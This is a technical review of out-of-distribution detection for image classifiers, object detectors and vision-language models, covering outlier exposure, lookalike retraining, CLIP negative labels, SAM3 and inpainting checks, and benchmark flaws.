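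They argue, in part, that nobody can say exactly where "out-of-distribution" (OOD) begins. When they moderately brightened CIFAR-10 pictures, a network's accuracy fell by about 13%, but it still labelled more than 80% of them correctly. Whether these pictures are OOD is a matter of opinion, but anyone with the correct labels can check whether an answer is wrong. They also point out that a monitor that rejects every unusual picture and accepts every ordinary one will block some correct answers and let some wrong ones through.

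To measure the second problem, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They tested it on two networks, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers as the familiar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector stopped a median of less than 93% of the wrong answers, and the rest were mistakes on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

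The share of wrong answers that a perfect OOD detector would stop depends on the network's accuracy and the number of unfamiliar objects it is shown. Bitterwolf and colleagues' ResNet-50 is 80.4% accurate on ImageNet, so it mislabels about 9,800 of the 50,000 validation images. It must also mislabel all 5,879 NINCO images, because it was never taught their classes. A perfect detector would stop only 5,879 of these 15,679 wrong answers, or 37%.

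The choice of standard can also change which monitor looks better. In an invented example, a network labels 100 pictures, and two monitors reject some of them.

| Pictures | Number | Rejected by monitor A | Rejected by monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, labelled correctly | 70 | 3 | 2 |
| Familiar, labelled wrongly | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| New class, so always labelled wrongly | 20 | 16 | 14 |

A is the better OOD detector because it rejects more of the new objects (80% versus 70%) and fewer of the familiar ones (5%, or 4 of 80, versus 12.5%). But B is better at catching errors because it stops more of the 30 wrong answers (22 versus 17) and blocks fewer of the 70 correct ones (2 versus 3).

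Yang and colleagues found such a reversal when they compared two real scores on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD. The maximum logit was slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes (AUROC 0.805 against 0.798) but worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones (0.841 against 0.869). The two scores ranked the new objects almost identically. The maximum logit gained its small lead by giving higher scores to familiar pictures that the network had mislabelled. This raises the AUROC for detecting new classes, but a safety monitor should give those pictures lower scores.

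Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 scenarios and likewise found that the two standards ranked them differently. They tested no ImageNet classifiers, but Yang and colleagues' results extend the finding to those networks, with MSP the best of nine scores at detecting errors in every comparison.

Some users still need to distinguish new classes from other errors. For example, a system that collects pictures of unknown objects in order to learn them does not need pictures of familiar objects that the network mislabelled. Counting all errors together can also hide a failure on lookalikes. Suppose 1% of the pictures a network sees in use show new objects, and it is 80.4% accurate on the rest. Then 1,000 pictures will include 10 new objects and about 194 mislabelled familiar ones. A monitor that catches 150 of the familiar mistakes and none of the new objects still catches 74% of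 all wrong answers. Reporting the two kinds of error separately would show that it misses every new object.

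## Road-scene detectors trained on lookalikes

Developers can show a network unfamiliar objects during training instead of checking its answers afterwards. The moon detector learned to reject Mars and Saturn this way, but its makers knew that planets would appear. Developers of real systems have to hope that training on the unfamiliar objects they choose also teaches the network to reject others.

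### Teaching a classifier to be unsure

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain on a chosen set of unfamiliar images, called outliers. The total penalty has two parts:

penalty = average of −log p(correct class) on familiar images + α × average of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ on outliers

Here K is the number of classes, pₖ is the probability of class k, and α sets the weight of the outliers. The first part is the ordinary training penalty. The second is lowest when every class gets the same probability. The fruit classifier gave a red billiard ball probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, which makes the second part 2.14. If each fruit had a probability of one third, it would be 1.10, the lowest possible value, so training on the ball pushes the three logits closer together.

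Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure, using twice as many outliers as familiar pictures in each training step. Outlier exposure improved detection of new objects in most of the six collections tested. It did not help with handwritten digits, probably because they look so unlike natural photographs.

The network also became worse at naming familiar objects. Its accuracy fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and by over 10% under covariate shift, which was tested with pictures of the same classes from two other collections and with CIFAR-10 pictures altered by effects such as blur, fog and snow. A likely reason is that a dog in fog, like many outliers, lacks some familiar features. If the network has learned to give such pictures nearly equal logits, a small disturbance can give the wrong class the highest one. A system that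 has to work in bad weather might lose more from this training than it gains.

The alternative is to add a class for everything else. Li and colleagues did this in their network for keyboards and porcupines, but the network did not reliably put hamsters or mice in that class. Its only training examples of "other" were cups and skyscrapers, so it never had to learn to tell a porcupine from another small animal. It could have labelled anything furry or spiny "porcupine" without making a mistake on the training pictures, and it would then have labelled a hamster "porcupine" too.

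The experiment measured how similar two classes are by comparing their names in a language model. The hamster is a clearer example than the mouse, because the word "mouse" may be close to "keyboard" for reasons unrelated to the animals in the pictures.

### Before there is a box

Object detectors already have a background category for things they should ignore. A detector typically considers about a thousand candidate boxes and scores how likely each is to contain an object. Researchers call this score objectness. Some detectors compute it separately, while others treat a box as background if its scores for all the classes are low.

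An OOD filter can reject a box around a deer that the detector has labeled "horse", but only after the detector has drawn the box. Training the detector to give the deer a low objectness score would prevent the false box from appearing.

Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, tried this with lookalikes. A large language model suggested categories that resemble each trained class, and one category could be the lookalike for several classes, such as cats and dogs. The researchers took about 2,000 pictures of these categories from Caltech 256, a collection of object photographs. The pictures are real, although the researchers describe the set as "synthesized". They ran a second detector on each picture and discarded any in which it found a trained class.

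They mixed these pictures with the original training images and trained the detector for 20 more passes. The penalty was

penalty = penalty on familiar images + λ × penalty on lookalikes

where λ sets the weight of the lookalikes. In the second part, every object counts as background, so the detector is penalized for giving it a high score under any name.

The main tests used detectors trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. Wu and colleagues ran them on 1,000 near-OOD and 1,000 far-OOD pictures from OpenImages, a large, varied photo collection. Any box with a confidence of at least 0.25 counted as a false detection. The table also shows results for a nearest-neighbour filter, which rejects a box if its features are far from those of the closest training examples.

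| Detector and test set | Original | Filter only | Retrained only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, near | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| YOLOv10, far | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |
| Faster R-CNN, near | 2,576 | 1,302 | 394 | 207 |
| Faster R-CNN, far | 1,634 | 813 | 242 | 167 |
| RT-DETR, near | 3,145 | 1,952 | 967 | 525 |
| RT-DETR, far | 1,220 | 708 | 426 | 240 |

For YOLOv10, a fast detector, retraining and the filter together cut false detections from 1,367 to 127, a 91% reduction that is the paper's headline figure. Retraining alone cut them to 218, a reduction of 84%, while the filter alone cut them only to 734. Retraining also worked well for Faster R-CNN, an older design that proposes boxes before naming them, and somewhat less well for RT-DETR, which is based on a transformer.

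The gains were smaller for detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, whose 20 classes include cats, birds and chairs. Retraining alone removed 67% of YOLOv10's false detections and about half of those from the other two detectors. This may be because everyday photographs contain more lookalikes for animals and furniture than for cars and trucks.

The same method can correct a particular mistake after a developer has noticed it. Detectors trained on BDD100K often labelled horses as pedestrians. After further training with about 100 pictures of horses, false pedestrian detections on the remaining 900 or so fell from over 1,000 to roughly 300. Results were similar for monkeys and cattle. In a separate test that varied the number of horse pictures, 64 removed more than 60% of the false detections and 200 removed more than 80%, with little improvement beyond that.

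### What the retrained detector loses

The usual measure of a detector's performance on familiar objects is mean average precision (mAP). It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the detector finds the listed objects, names them correctly and draws few false boxes. Retraining lowered YOLOv10's mAP on driving scenes only slightly, from 0.263 to 0.256. The scores for small and partly hidden objects hardly changed, but the small-object score was only 0.028 before retraining, so it could not have fallen much.

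For Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues also dropped any box that scored higher as background than as any class. On driving scenes, this change alone lowered mAP only slightly, from 0.264 to 0.252, but recall, the share of listed objects that the detector finds, fell from 72% to 64%. That loss could matter on a road, and one of the dropped boxes contained a distant, partly hidden car. The share of boxes that were correct rose from 61% to 76%.

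The filter has a cost too. Its threshold accepts 95% of the boxes on familiar pictures, so about one in twenty is rejected.

The most serious risk of retraining a detector on lookalikes may be that it stops detecting real obstacles, which would show up as a drop in false detections. A car that mistakes a horse for a pedestrian will probably brake. If retraining makes its detector classify the horse as background, the car may no longer have a reason to stop. Other sensors might still report an obstacle, but if they don't, the car is less safe than when it mislabeled the horse.

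### Wrong names and missing boxes

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) measures these two errors separately. This matters, for example, in a hypothetical test where a detector that knows horses but not zebras is shown 100 zebras.

| Detector | Named "horse" | Flagged as unknown | No box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| With a filter that catches half | 20 | 20 | 60 |
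| Retrained to treat lookalikes as background | 8 | 0 | 92 |
| Retrained with an "unknown" class | 8 | 60 | 32 |

The last two detectors make equally few naming errors, but one finds 60 more zebras than the other. AUROC and FPR95 cannot show this difference because they are computed only from the boxes a detector draws. On one of the older test sets, a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K drew no boxes on 59% of the pictures, so those pictures had no effect on its results.

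To create a better test, Montoya and colleagues sorted pictures from OpenImages and COCO, another large photograph collection, by how closely they resembled the training classes. For detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, the near sets contain 2,082 pictures of objects such as zebras, foxes, leopards and laptops (which resemble televisions). The far sets contain 2,117 pictures of less similar objects. For detectors trained on BDD100K, they made only "farther" sets, with 3,568 pictures, because everyday photographs differ so much from driving scenes. These sets might therefore include pictures that Wu and colleagues would call near for a BDD100K detector.

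The detectors found near objects more easily than far ones, but also mislabeled them as a trained class more often. They usually drew no box around far and farther objects. On average, the filters correctly flagged about 14% of the unknown objects in the near sets. In the farther sets, filters that use features flagged about 9%, and most others flagged about 3%.

Near-OOD images are usually harder for a classifier than far-OOD ones. But a detector has to find the object first, and resemblance to a familiar object helps with that. A zebra may look enough like a horse for the detector to draw a box around it, and a filter can then flag it. These figures depend on complete labels, because finding an unknown object that nobody has labelled doesn't improve a detector's score.

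### Familiar objects in the wrong set

Both groups made new test sets partly because they had found faults in the standard benchmark for this task. The benchmark's unfamiliar pictures should contain no objects from the training classes, but Wu and colleagues found such objects in 104 of the 1,852 pictures they searched with a detector that recognizes more than 500 categories. Although these 104 pictures made up less than 6% of the set, the familiar objects in them accounted for about 13% of all detections, because many other pictures had no detections.

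As in the contaminated ImageNet tests, correct answers on these objects counted as errors. According to Wu and colleagues, this raised the measured FPR95 by 9.9 percentage points for PASCAL VOC and 5.6 for BDD100K. Montoya and colleagues found the same fault and checked the pictures by eye to remove the familiar objects. People and dining tables were among the most common.

The reverse fault, unfamiliar objects in the familiar pictures, distorts the threshold and so penalizes a filter for recognizing those objects as unfamiliar. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes on familiar pictures, 950 on listed objects and 50 on camels that it calls horses. At the FPR95 threshold, the filter can reject only 5% of the boxes, or 50. If it correctly rates the camels as stranger than everything else, the camels take up all 50 rejections, and the threshold has to accept every listed object. Without the camels,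 the filter could reject about 48 of the 950 listed objects, so the threshold would be stricter and the filter would catch more unfamiliar objects in the test.

Wu and colleagues estimate that 17% of the familiar pictures in BDD100K and 9% of those in PASCAL VOC contain an unlisted object. They also show that odd-looking members of the trained classes, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, loosen the threshold. Removing these lowered the nearest-neighbour filter's FPR95 on one test from 54% to 45%. But they do belong to the trained classes, and a detector in use will encounter some, so 54% is the more realistic figure.

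Their own test sets may have a different bias. They cleaned these sets by discarding any picture in which another detector found a trained class. If that detector mistook a bear statue for a person, they would have discarded the picture, even though it shows the kind of lookalike the test needs. The remaining pictures could then be easier than those a deployed detector would face.

### Painting strange objects into streets

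Developers can train a detector to report unknown objects by adding an extra class for them, as in the last row of the zebra table. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) did this with artificial images in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got a list of 90, including animals and household items. They then used an image generator to add these objects to real street scenes, either on empty road or in place of a familiar object.

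The generator sometimes produced the wrong object. When prompted to replace a car with a penguin, it might paint another car, which would then go into the training set as an unknown object. To find such mistakes, the researchers used a second detector, which looks for objects named in text. It found 1,307 cars that the generator had replaced with other cars. Restoring the originals raised the trained detector's average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%, which suggests that mislabelled outliers can make a detector worse at detecting the familiar objects they resemble.

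The final training set had 10,702 images with 15,604 painted outliers. The table compares the method with an ordinary detector and with VOS on two collections of real images with unexpected objects. For the ordinary detector, a box with any label counted as finding the object. VOS generates outliers as feature vectors from the edges of the range each trained class covers, rather than as images.

| Detector | RoadObstacle: found (of 557) | RoadObstacle: false boxes | RoadAnomaly: found (of 731) | RoadAnomaly: false boxes |
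|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 142 | 144 | 445 | 6,772 |
| VOS | 16 | 17 | 291 | 2,359 |
| Trained on painted outliers | 474 | 471 | 419 | 1,222 |

Training a detector on painted outliers raised the share of objects it found on RoadObstacle from 25% to 85%, although about half of its boxes were false. On RoadAnomaly, this detector found slightly fewer objects than the ordinary one but drew far fewer false boxes. VOS did badly because its outliers affect how the detector judges a box but don't teach it to draw one.

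Training on the outliers lowered mAP on familiar objects by about two percentage points. The drop was 3.5 points for bicycles but only 1.2 for cars, partly because bicycles were rarer in the training pictures and the generator had painted over some of them. Using a quarter of the outliers kept most of the benefit with almost no drop in mAP.

The method also worked on kinds of object missing from its training. Twenty of the 90 painted categories also appeared in the test pictures. When Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 and retrained the detector, its average precision fell by at most 1.5 points on three test collections. Removing 20 other categories lowered it by up to half a point. For a second detector, removing either set lowered precision on one collection by about four points, which suggests that the variety of training objects mattered more than whether they matched those in the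 test pictures.

However, the painted objects were chosen for being out of place, and few would look like a car or a pedestrian. The results show that a detector can learn to report strange objects on the road, but they provide little evidence about whether it would report one that resembles a familiar object.

In *Dream-Box*, Isaac-Medina and Breckon (2025) generated outliers closer to the trained classes by replacing objects in PASCAL VOC pictures with distorted versions. They used prompts such as one for a transparent object that seems both solid and liquid. In another version, they added random noise to the generator's internal representation of the class name. With too much noise the result no longer looked like an object, and with too little it still looked like the original class, which also happened with one bus at the best setting.

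The detector trained on these pictures had an AUROC of 0.80 at best, compared with 0.84 for the plain energy score, which needs no outliers, and 0.89 for VOS. Artificial near-misses therefore don't always help. The result is hard to compare with Ilyas and colleagues' because this detector had no extra class and the test covered only the boxes the detector drew. Isaac-Medina and Breckon had avoided an extra class because they expected it to fail on objects unlike the generated ones. The later street-scene results suggest this worry was too general.

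### Comparing small boxes with small boxes

It may also be possible to improve a filter without retraining the detector. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, apply a statistical test to each box. They start by assuming that the box contains a familiar object, and reject that assumption if the box's score would be very unusual for one.

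The PLUM method compares a box only with familiar boxes of similar size, and compares boxes cut off by the edge of the image only with others at the edge. A distant car produces different features from a close one, so a single threshold might reject many small cars and accept large unfamiliar objects.

In a simplified example from the paper, half the boxes are small and half are large. Familiar boxes have an average distance score of 10 if they are small and 0 if they are large, with a standard deviation of 1. Unfamiliar boxes score 2 higher on average at each size. If we compare a familiar and an unfamiliar box of the same size, the unfamiliar one has the higher score 92% of the time. If the sizes differ, the small box almost always has the higher score, so the order is right only half the time. With a single ranking for all boxes, the AUROC is therefore

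0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.71

Ranking each size separately raises it to 0.92.

PLUM's score is a Mahalanobis distance with its sign reversed, so a low score means an unusual box, and the method also corrects for size differences within each group. If a group contains n familiar reference boxes, the rank of a new box is

u = (1 + number of reference boxes with an equal or lower score) / (n + 1)

If only one of 999 reference boxes scores as low as the new box, u is 0.002. PLUM assigned this value to a giraffe that a detector had labelled "horse" with 96% confidence, and assigned 0.92 to a real horse. Rejecting every box with u below 0.05 should reject at most about 5% of familiar objects in each group, if the reference boxes are representative of the familiar boxes the detector will see.

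The method also takes its features from earlier in the detector, before the layers that only find and name the trained classes. Those layers may lose the information that distinguishes a giraffe from a horse. On the standard benchmark, PLUM's AUROC ranged from 0.915 to 0.975, higher than that of any other method in the comparison that used no external model.

The guarantee covers false alarms on familiar objects, but it doesn't cover how many unfamiliar objects the test will catch. A lookalike with the features of a real horse would be ranked the same as one. Like any filter, PLUM also can't test an object if the detector draws no box around it.

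### Lookalikes that training did not include

The road-scene results show some transfer to new objects, since Wu and colleagues chose test categories that did not overlap with the training lookalikes. It is less clear whether the detectors learned to distinguish lookalikes from real objects or just became less confident in general. During retraining, YOLOv10's average confidence in its false detections on near pictures fell from 0.46 to 0.29, not far above the cut-off of 0.25.

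A further experiment suggests that the detector became more cautious in general. Wu and colleagues ranked possible training categories by how similar their pictures were to each trained class, then retrained the detector on either the most or the least similar ones. False detections on near pictures fell from 770 to 233 with the most similar categories and to 239 with the least similar. The gap was larger when categories were ranked by the similarity of their names, with 143 false detections for the most similar and 226 for the least. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on close resemblance. This is encouraging for objects nobody anticipated, but it gives little reason to expect that the detector has learned the fine distinctions needed to reject the closest lookalikes.

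Some of the improvement may be unrelated to lookalikes. Maps of which image regions most affected YOLOv10 suggest that it had often detected "birds" in green, leafy backgrounds. After retraining, it relied more on the objects themselves. No longer mistaking foliage for birds would reduce false detections even if the model were no better at telling a bird from a bird-shaped object.

Many of the errors the PASCAL VOC detector still made with the filter were of this second kind. It labelled a white tiger cub as a cat, a narrow bench as a chair, a plant with a bird-like posture as a bird and a clothed bear sculpture as a person. Wu and colleagues attribute the last two errors to reliance on outlines and suggest that finer features, such as feathers or the structure of a face, might help.

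The experiments with animals could have measured transfer between lookalikes more directly. Wu and colleagues retrained the road-scene detector separately on horses, monkeys and cattle, but reported results only for new pictures of the kind of animal used in retraining. Testing the horse-trained detector on pictures of cattle would show whether it had learned that large animals are not pedestrians or only that horses are not pedestrians.

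## Models that can name far more objects

Retraining a road-scene detector on a hundred pictures of horses teaches it about only one kind of lookalike. Models trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures from the web have very probably already been trained on pictures of horses, cattle and planets, along with their names. Developers can use such a model as the classifier or to check a smaller model's answers. The developers of the moon detector would then not need to collect pictures of Mars, but "planet" would still have to be included among the possible answers in some way.

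### Matching a picture to names

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of features and one that turns text into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both so that a picture has a high cosine similarity to its own caption and a low one to other pictures' captions. To use CLIP as a classifier, as *NegRefine* (2025) describes, a developer writes a sentence such as "This is a dog" for each class, and the predicted class is the one whose sentence best matches the picture. To add a class, the developer only has to supply its name.

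The simplest OOD score for CLIP, called MCM, applies softmax to the similarities and takes the top probability. It is the MSP again, with names in place of trained classes, so the probabilities still have to add up to 100% over the known names. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) adds a long list of other names. Its score, NegLabel, is the share of the total that goes to the known names:

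score = Σ_known e^(100s) / (Σ_known e^(100s) + Σ_other e^(100s))

where s is the picture's similarity to a name, and the factor of 100 stretches the small differences between similarities.

In an example with invented numbers, the known names are "moon", "street" and "face". A picture of the full Moon has a similarity of 0.30 to "moon", and a picture of Mars has 0.27. Neither picture has a similarity above 0.18 to the other two names, so the model labels both "moon" with a probability above 99.9%. If "planet" is added, with a similarity of 0.27 for the Moon and 0.30 for Mars, the probability of "moon" becomes 95% for the picture of the Moon and 5% for the picture of Mars.

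| Other names in the list | Full Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| "planet" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 unrelated names | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| The same 10,000 in 100 groups | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| The same groups, with "planet" added to one | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The second row assumes a similarity of 0.20 between each unrelated name and either picture. Mars scores low even without "planet", because it fits "moon" slightly less well than the Moon does. But thousands of weak matches also lower the real Moon's score. NegLabel therefore divides the names into random groups, computes the score within each group and averages the results. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same grouping. In NegLabel's tests, grouping lowered FPR95 by 2.8 percentage points. In the moon example, it also weakens the effect of "planet", the one name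 that matters, because that name now affects only one group in a hundred.

Choosing the names raises a similar difficulty. NegLabel selects names far in meaning from the known ones, which lowered FPR95 by 6.6 points compared with random names. But "planet" is close in meaning to "moon", so a rule that works well on average could leave out the name needed to detect a lookalike. Lengthening the list helped at first and then made detection worse. In *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) avoid a fixed list by training a text generator on top of CLIP to propose candidate names for each picture. A picture of Mars might then produce "planet" even if nobody had expected planets.

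Even a list that includes "Mercury" can't separate Mercury from the full Moon if CLIP's image network gives them the same features.

### Asking a second model to find the same object

*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) checks an object detector with SAM3, a model that takes a short text prompt such as "cow" and marks the matching objects in a picture. The detector first draws its boxes and labels them. The method then prompts SAM3 once with each label the detector has used, and SAM3 returns its own boxes with confidence scores. If one of these overlaps the detector's box and has a high enough confidence, the method accepts the object as familiar; otherwise, it rejects the object. In the paper's example, a detector labels an elephant "cow", SAM3 finds no cow there, and the method rejects the object.

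The measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area inside both boxes divided by the area inside at least one. Görnhardt and colleagues require at least 0.2, which is lenient. Two identical boxes still pass when one is shifted sideways from the other by up to two-thirds of its width.

Unlike NegLabel, this method needs no name for the unfamiliar object. It also requires no retraining, so it works with any detector whose class names SAM3 can use as prompts. The table gives each method's FPR95. Here, MCM scores each object after cropping it from the picture, and RONIN uses image generation.

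| Detector's training images | Unfamiliar pictures | MCM | RONIN | SAM3-O2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | COCO | 62.5% | 25.4% | 6.6% |
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 71.5% | 18.9% | 16.5% |
| BDD100K | COCO | 95.6% | 26.0% | 4.6% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 92.2% | 23.3% | 5.0% |

These tests keep familiar and unfamiliar objects in separate pictures, which makes them easier than real use. The method did best in them without the overlap requirement, even though a cow anywhere in the picture would then confirm every box labelled "cow". Görnhardt and colleagues therefore ran a further test on COCO pictures that could contain both kinds of object. SAM3-O2D2 accepted 16.2% of the unfamiliar objects with the overlap requirement and 20.6% without it, while RONIN accepted 51.2%. The 16.2% figure is more realistic for a street or a living room than the results from separate pictures.

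The detector labelled one unfamiliar object, a pineapple, "potted plant", and SAM3 wrongly confirmed the label. A pineapple's crown does look like a small plant, and because each prompt contains only the detector's own answer, SAM3 never compared "potted plant" with "pineapple". A developer could also prompt SAM3 with likely lookalikes and compare the confidences, but would again have to think of the lookalikes first. Görnhardt and colleagues suggest adding descriptive adjectives to the prompts. They did not sort their test objects by resemblance to the trained classes, so their averages can't show how often SAM3 wrongly confirms close lookalikes.

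The method also rejected an armchair that the detector had correctly called a chair, but such mistakes were rare. On PASCAL VOC, with the threshold set to reject 5% of the detections in familiar pictures, real objects that SAM3 had failed to confirm made up only 0.27 percentage points of that 5%. The other 4.73 points were the detector's own errors, such as a wrong name or a box around nothing. Guérin and colleagues judge a monitor by the wrong answers it stops, so by their standard most of these rejections were successes.

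Another apparent failure was a fault in the test. SAM3 correctly confirmed a bottle in an OpenImages picture that was supposed to contain no familiar objects. Görnhardt and colleagues found familiar objects in such pictures more often in OpenImages than in COCO, which may partly explain the 16.5% in the table.

The detector drew no box in 37% to 76% of the unfamiliar pictures, depending on the detector and the collection, so SAM3-O2D2 had nothing to check in those pictures.

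### Repainting the object

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces RONIN, which erases part of the picture inside the detector's box and has an image generator fill the gap, with the predicted class as the prompt. If the detector's label is "sheep", the generator paints a sheep, so the result should look much like the original if the object is a sheep and unlike it if the object is a deer.

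Generated pictures vary, so Nguyen and colleagues combine three similarities:

score = (original to name)^α × (original to repainted)^β / (repainted to name)

The exponents α and β set the weight of each part. The division corrects for names that match even a good picture only weakly. With both exponents at 1 and invented similarities, a real sheep might score 0.30 × 0.90 / 0.30 = 0.90, and the deer 0.24 × 0.50 / 0.30 = 0.40. The score works less well when the generator repaints Mars as the Moon, because it replaces one round disc with another. If the similarity is 0.85 between the two discs and 0.27 between Mars and "moon", the score is 0.77.

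Nguyen and colleagues propose handling close lookalikes by telling the generator what to avoid. For the label "horse", the prompt would exclude donkeys, zebras, mules, ponies and camels, so that the generated animal looks less like them. A language model or a database of related concepts can supply the exclusions. For the moon detector, the prompt would specify a moon that does not look like a planet, which helps only if the generator can depict the difference.

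Repainting is also slow. Görnhardt and colleagues measured 0.48 seconds per picture for the fastest RONIN setting they tried, against 0.1 seconds for SAM3-O2D2. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 13 metres in 0.48 seconds and 3 metres in 0.1 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some uses, such as sorting pictures from wildlife cameras, don't need an immediate answer.

### Animals with an extra leg

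A school might ask a vision-language model whether a student is holding a rifle or a clarinet. The answer is useful only if it depends on what the picture shows rather than on what similar pictures usually show. Researchers test for this with altered images of familiar things.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add one leg to each of 91 animals, then asked five leading models of the time to count the legs. The models averaged 2% correct, although they had made no mistakes on a sample of unaltered images. Across all seven of the paper's tasks, which included altered logos, flags and chessboards, the models gave the usual answer 76% of the time. A simple classifier trained on features from the image networks inside such models counted the legs correctly 95% of the time. The information was therefore present, but, as with the mottling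 in the moon detector, the final answer made too little use of it.

More recent models do better on a similar test but still make many errors. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images. Each pair has a normal image and a version in which the number of some part has changed, such as a car with six wheels. They asked 16 models to choose from four possible answers.

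| Viewer | Normal images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The best scores named in the paper are 64.6% for Gemma-4-31B and 62.1% for Qwen3.8-27B, both of which anyone can download. On average, the models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered images and some other wrong number for 11.4%. If they were just bad at counting, their errors should have been spread more evenly. The rise from 2% to 49.5% does not measure progress, because Vo and colleagues used different images and offered no list of answers.

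The models gave the usual number of parts for about two-thirds of the images with parts removed, and for 22% to 36% of those with parts added. A dog with three legs still has nearly everything that identifies a dog, so a model can recognize the animal and then give the number of legs that dogs have. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the picture rather than the wording triggers the usual answer. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points, presumably because it made the animal harder to recognize.

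Warning the models that some images had been altered also added 4.3 points. Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and turning it on for four of the downloadable models added 3.8 points. They did not report this comparison for either of the study's two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which might gain more.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, found that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary images to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Their prompts reminded the model of the usual fact before asking the question, which makes the test harsher than ordinary use. Crops and enlargements of the altered part improved both models' answers, but they made little difference to the answers of several downloadable models or made them worse.

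*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images* (2026) compared models' captions with reference captions and found that word-overlap scores were only about 1.5% to 5% lower on images that defy common sense. But a caption that says a five-legged dog has four legs may get every other word right, so a small drop in overlap can hide a serious mistake.

Tests on altered animals suggest that a second opinion from such a model would be weakest when an unfamiliar object differs from a familiar one in only a few small details. A clarinet held like a rifle is an example, since its pose and outline suggest a rifle. The evidence is indirect, because a five-legged dog is still a dog, not another object that looks like one.

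### Unfamiliar to which model?

A developer can check whether a class was in the training data of a classifier trained from random weights on a known set of pictures, but this is much harder for CLIP or SAM3. Methods such as MCM and RONIN are usually called "zero-shot". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) defines the term as using no images of the familiar classes to build or run the detector. This is narrower than the name suggests, because the test objects need not be new to the large model, which may already have trained on any number of elephant images. In *Zero-Shot Object-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection with Context-Aware Inpainting*, an earlier paper on RONIN, Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observe that companies increasingly supply models without access to their training data.

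An elephant can therefore be unfamiliar to the detector, which has no elephant class, and thoroughly familiar to the model that checks it. The tests of SAM3-O2D2 took their unfamiliar objects from COCO and OpenImages, two collections of mostly everyday photographs. They measure how well SAM3 can tell one common thing from another, and the results may be too optimistic for objects that SAM3 has never trained on. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 4% of the objects it trained on and 50% of those it did not. If 5% of the test objects are new to it, the measured rate is

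0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 50% = 6.3%

If half the objects are new, the error rate is 27%. The error rates in this example are invented, and the real share of new objects in the tests is unknown. For ImageNet classifiers, evidence that overlap with pretraining data improves results was mixed.

The overlap benefits many users, because most things that turn up on a road are common, and a checker trained on mattresses and deer will recognize them there too. The inflated figure is misleading only as evidence about rare or newly invented objects. Leaving a class out and retraining worked as a test for small networks, but it is hardly practical for a model of this size. Researchers could instead photograph products that went on sale after the model's training ended. New pictures of old objects would not be enough, and neither would generated pictures, since a generator has training data of its own. Sun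 and colleagues used both web pictures and generated ones, and they do not assume that either kind was absent from the models' training.

### Rare names, small objects and missing detail

A model may fail to name an object even when a name for it exists. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent on basic visual entity* reports a test by Moonshot AI in which models had to name specific things, such as a dog's exact breed. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 47.4%, followed by Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5 at 46.3%. Newer versions have since replaced both. All the models tested gave high confidence scores to wrong answers. According to The Decoder, obscure species and cultural artefacts appear less widely on the web than famous landmarks and logos.

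Some objects have no common name, such as a torn piece of machinery on a road or a home-made costume. For these, a list of other names can offer only rough matches like "metal" or "clothing", and a method that proposes names for each picture has the same problem. SAM3-O2D2 has an advantage here because it checks only whether the detector's own label fits. If the detector labels a twisted exhaust pipe a bicycle, SAM3-O2D2 can reject the label without naming the object, as long as SAM3 does not find a bicycle in it.

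Small objects remain harder for every method in the comparison. With the PASCAL VOC detector and COCO pictures, SAM3-O2D2 accepted 3.7% of large unfamiliar objects and 21.7% of small ones. RONIN accepted 87.0% of the small ones, and its AUROC for them was only 0.51. Poor light had a smaller effect, raising the share that SAM3-O2D2 accepted from 6.5% to 10.8%. Both effects would apply to a distant object at night.

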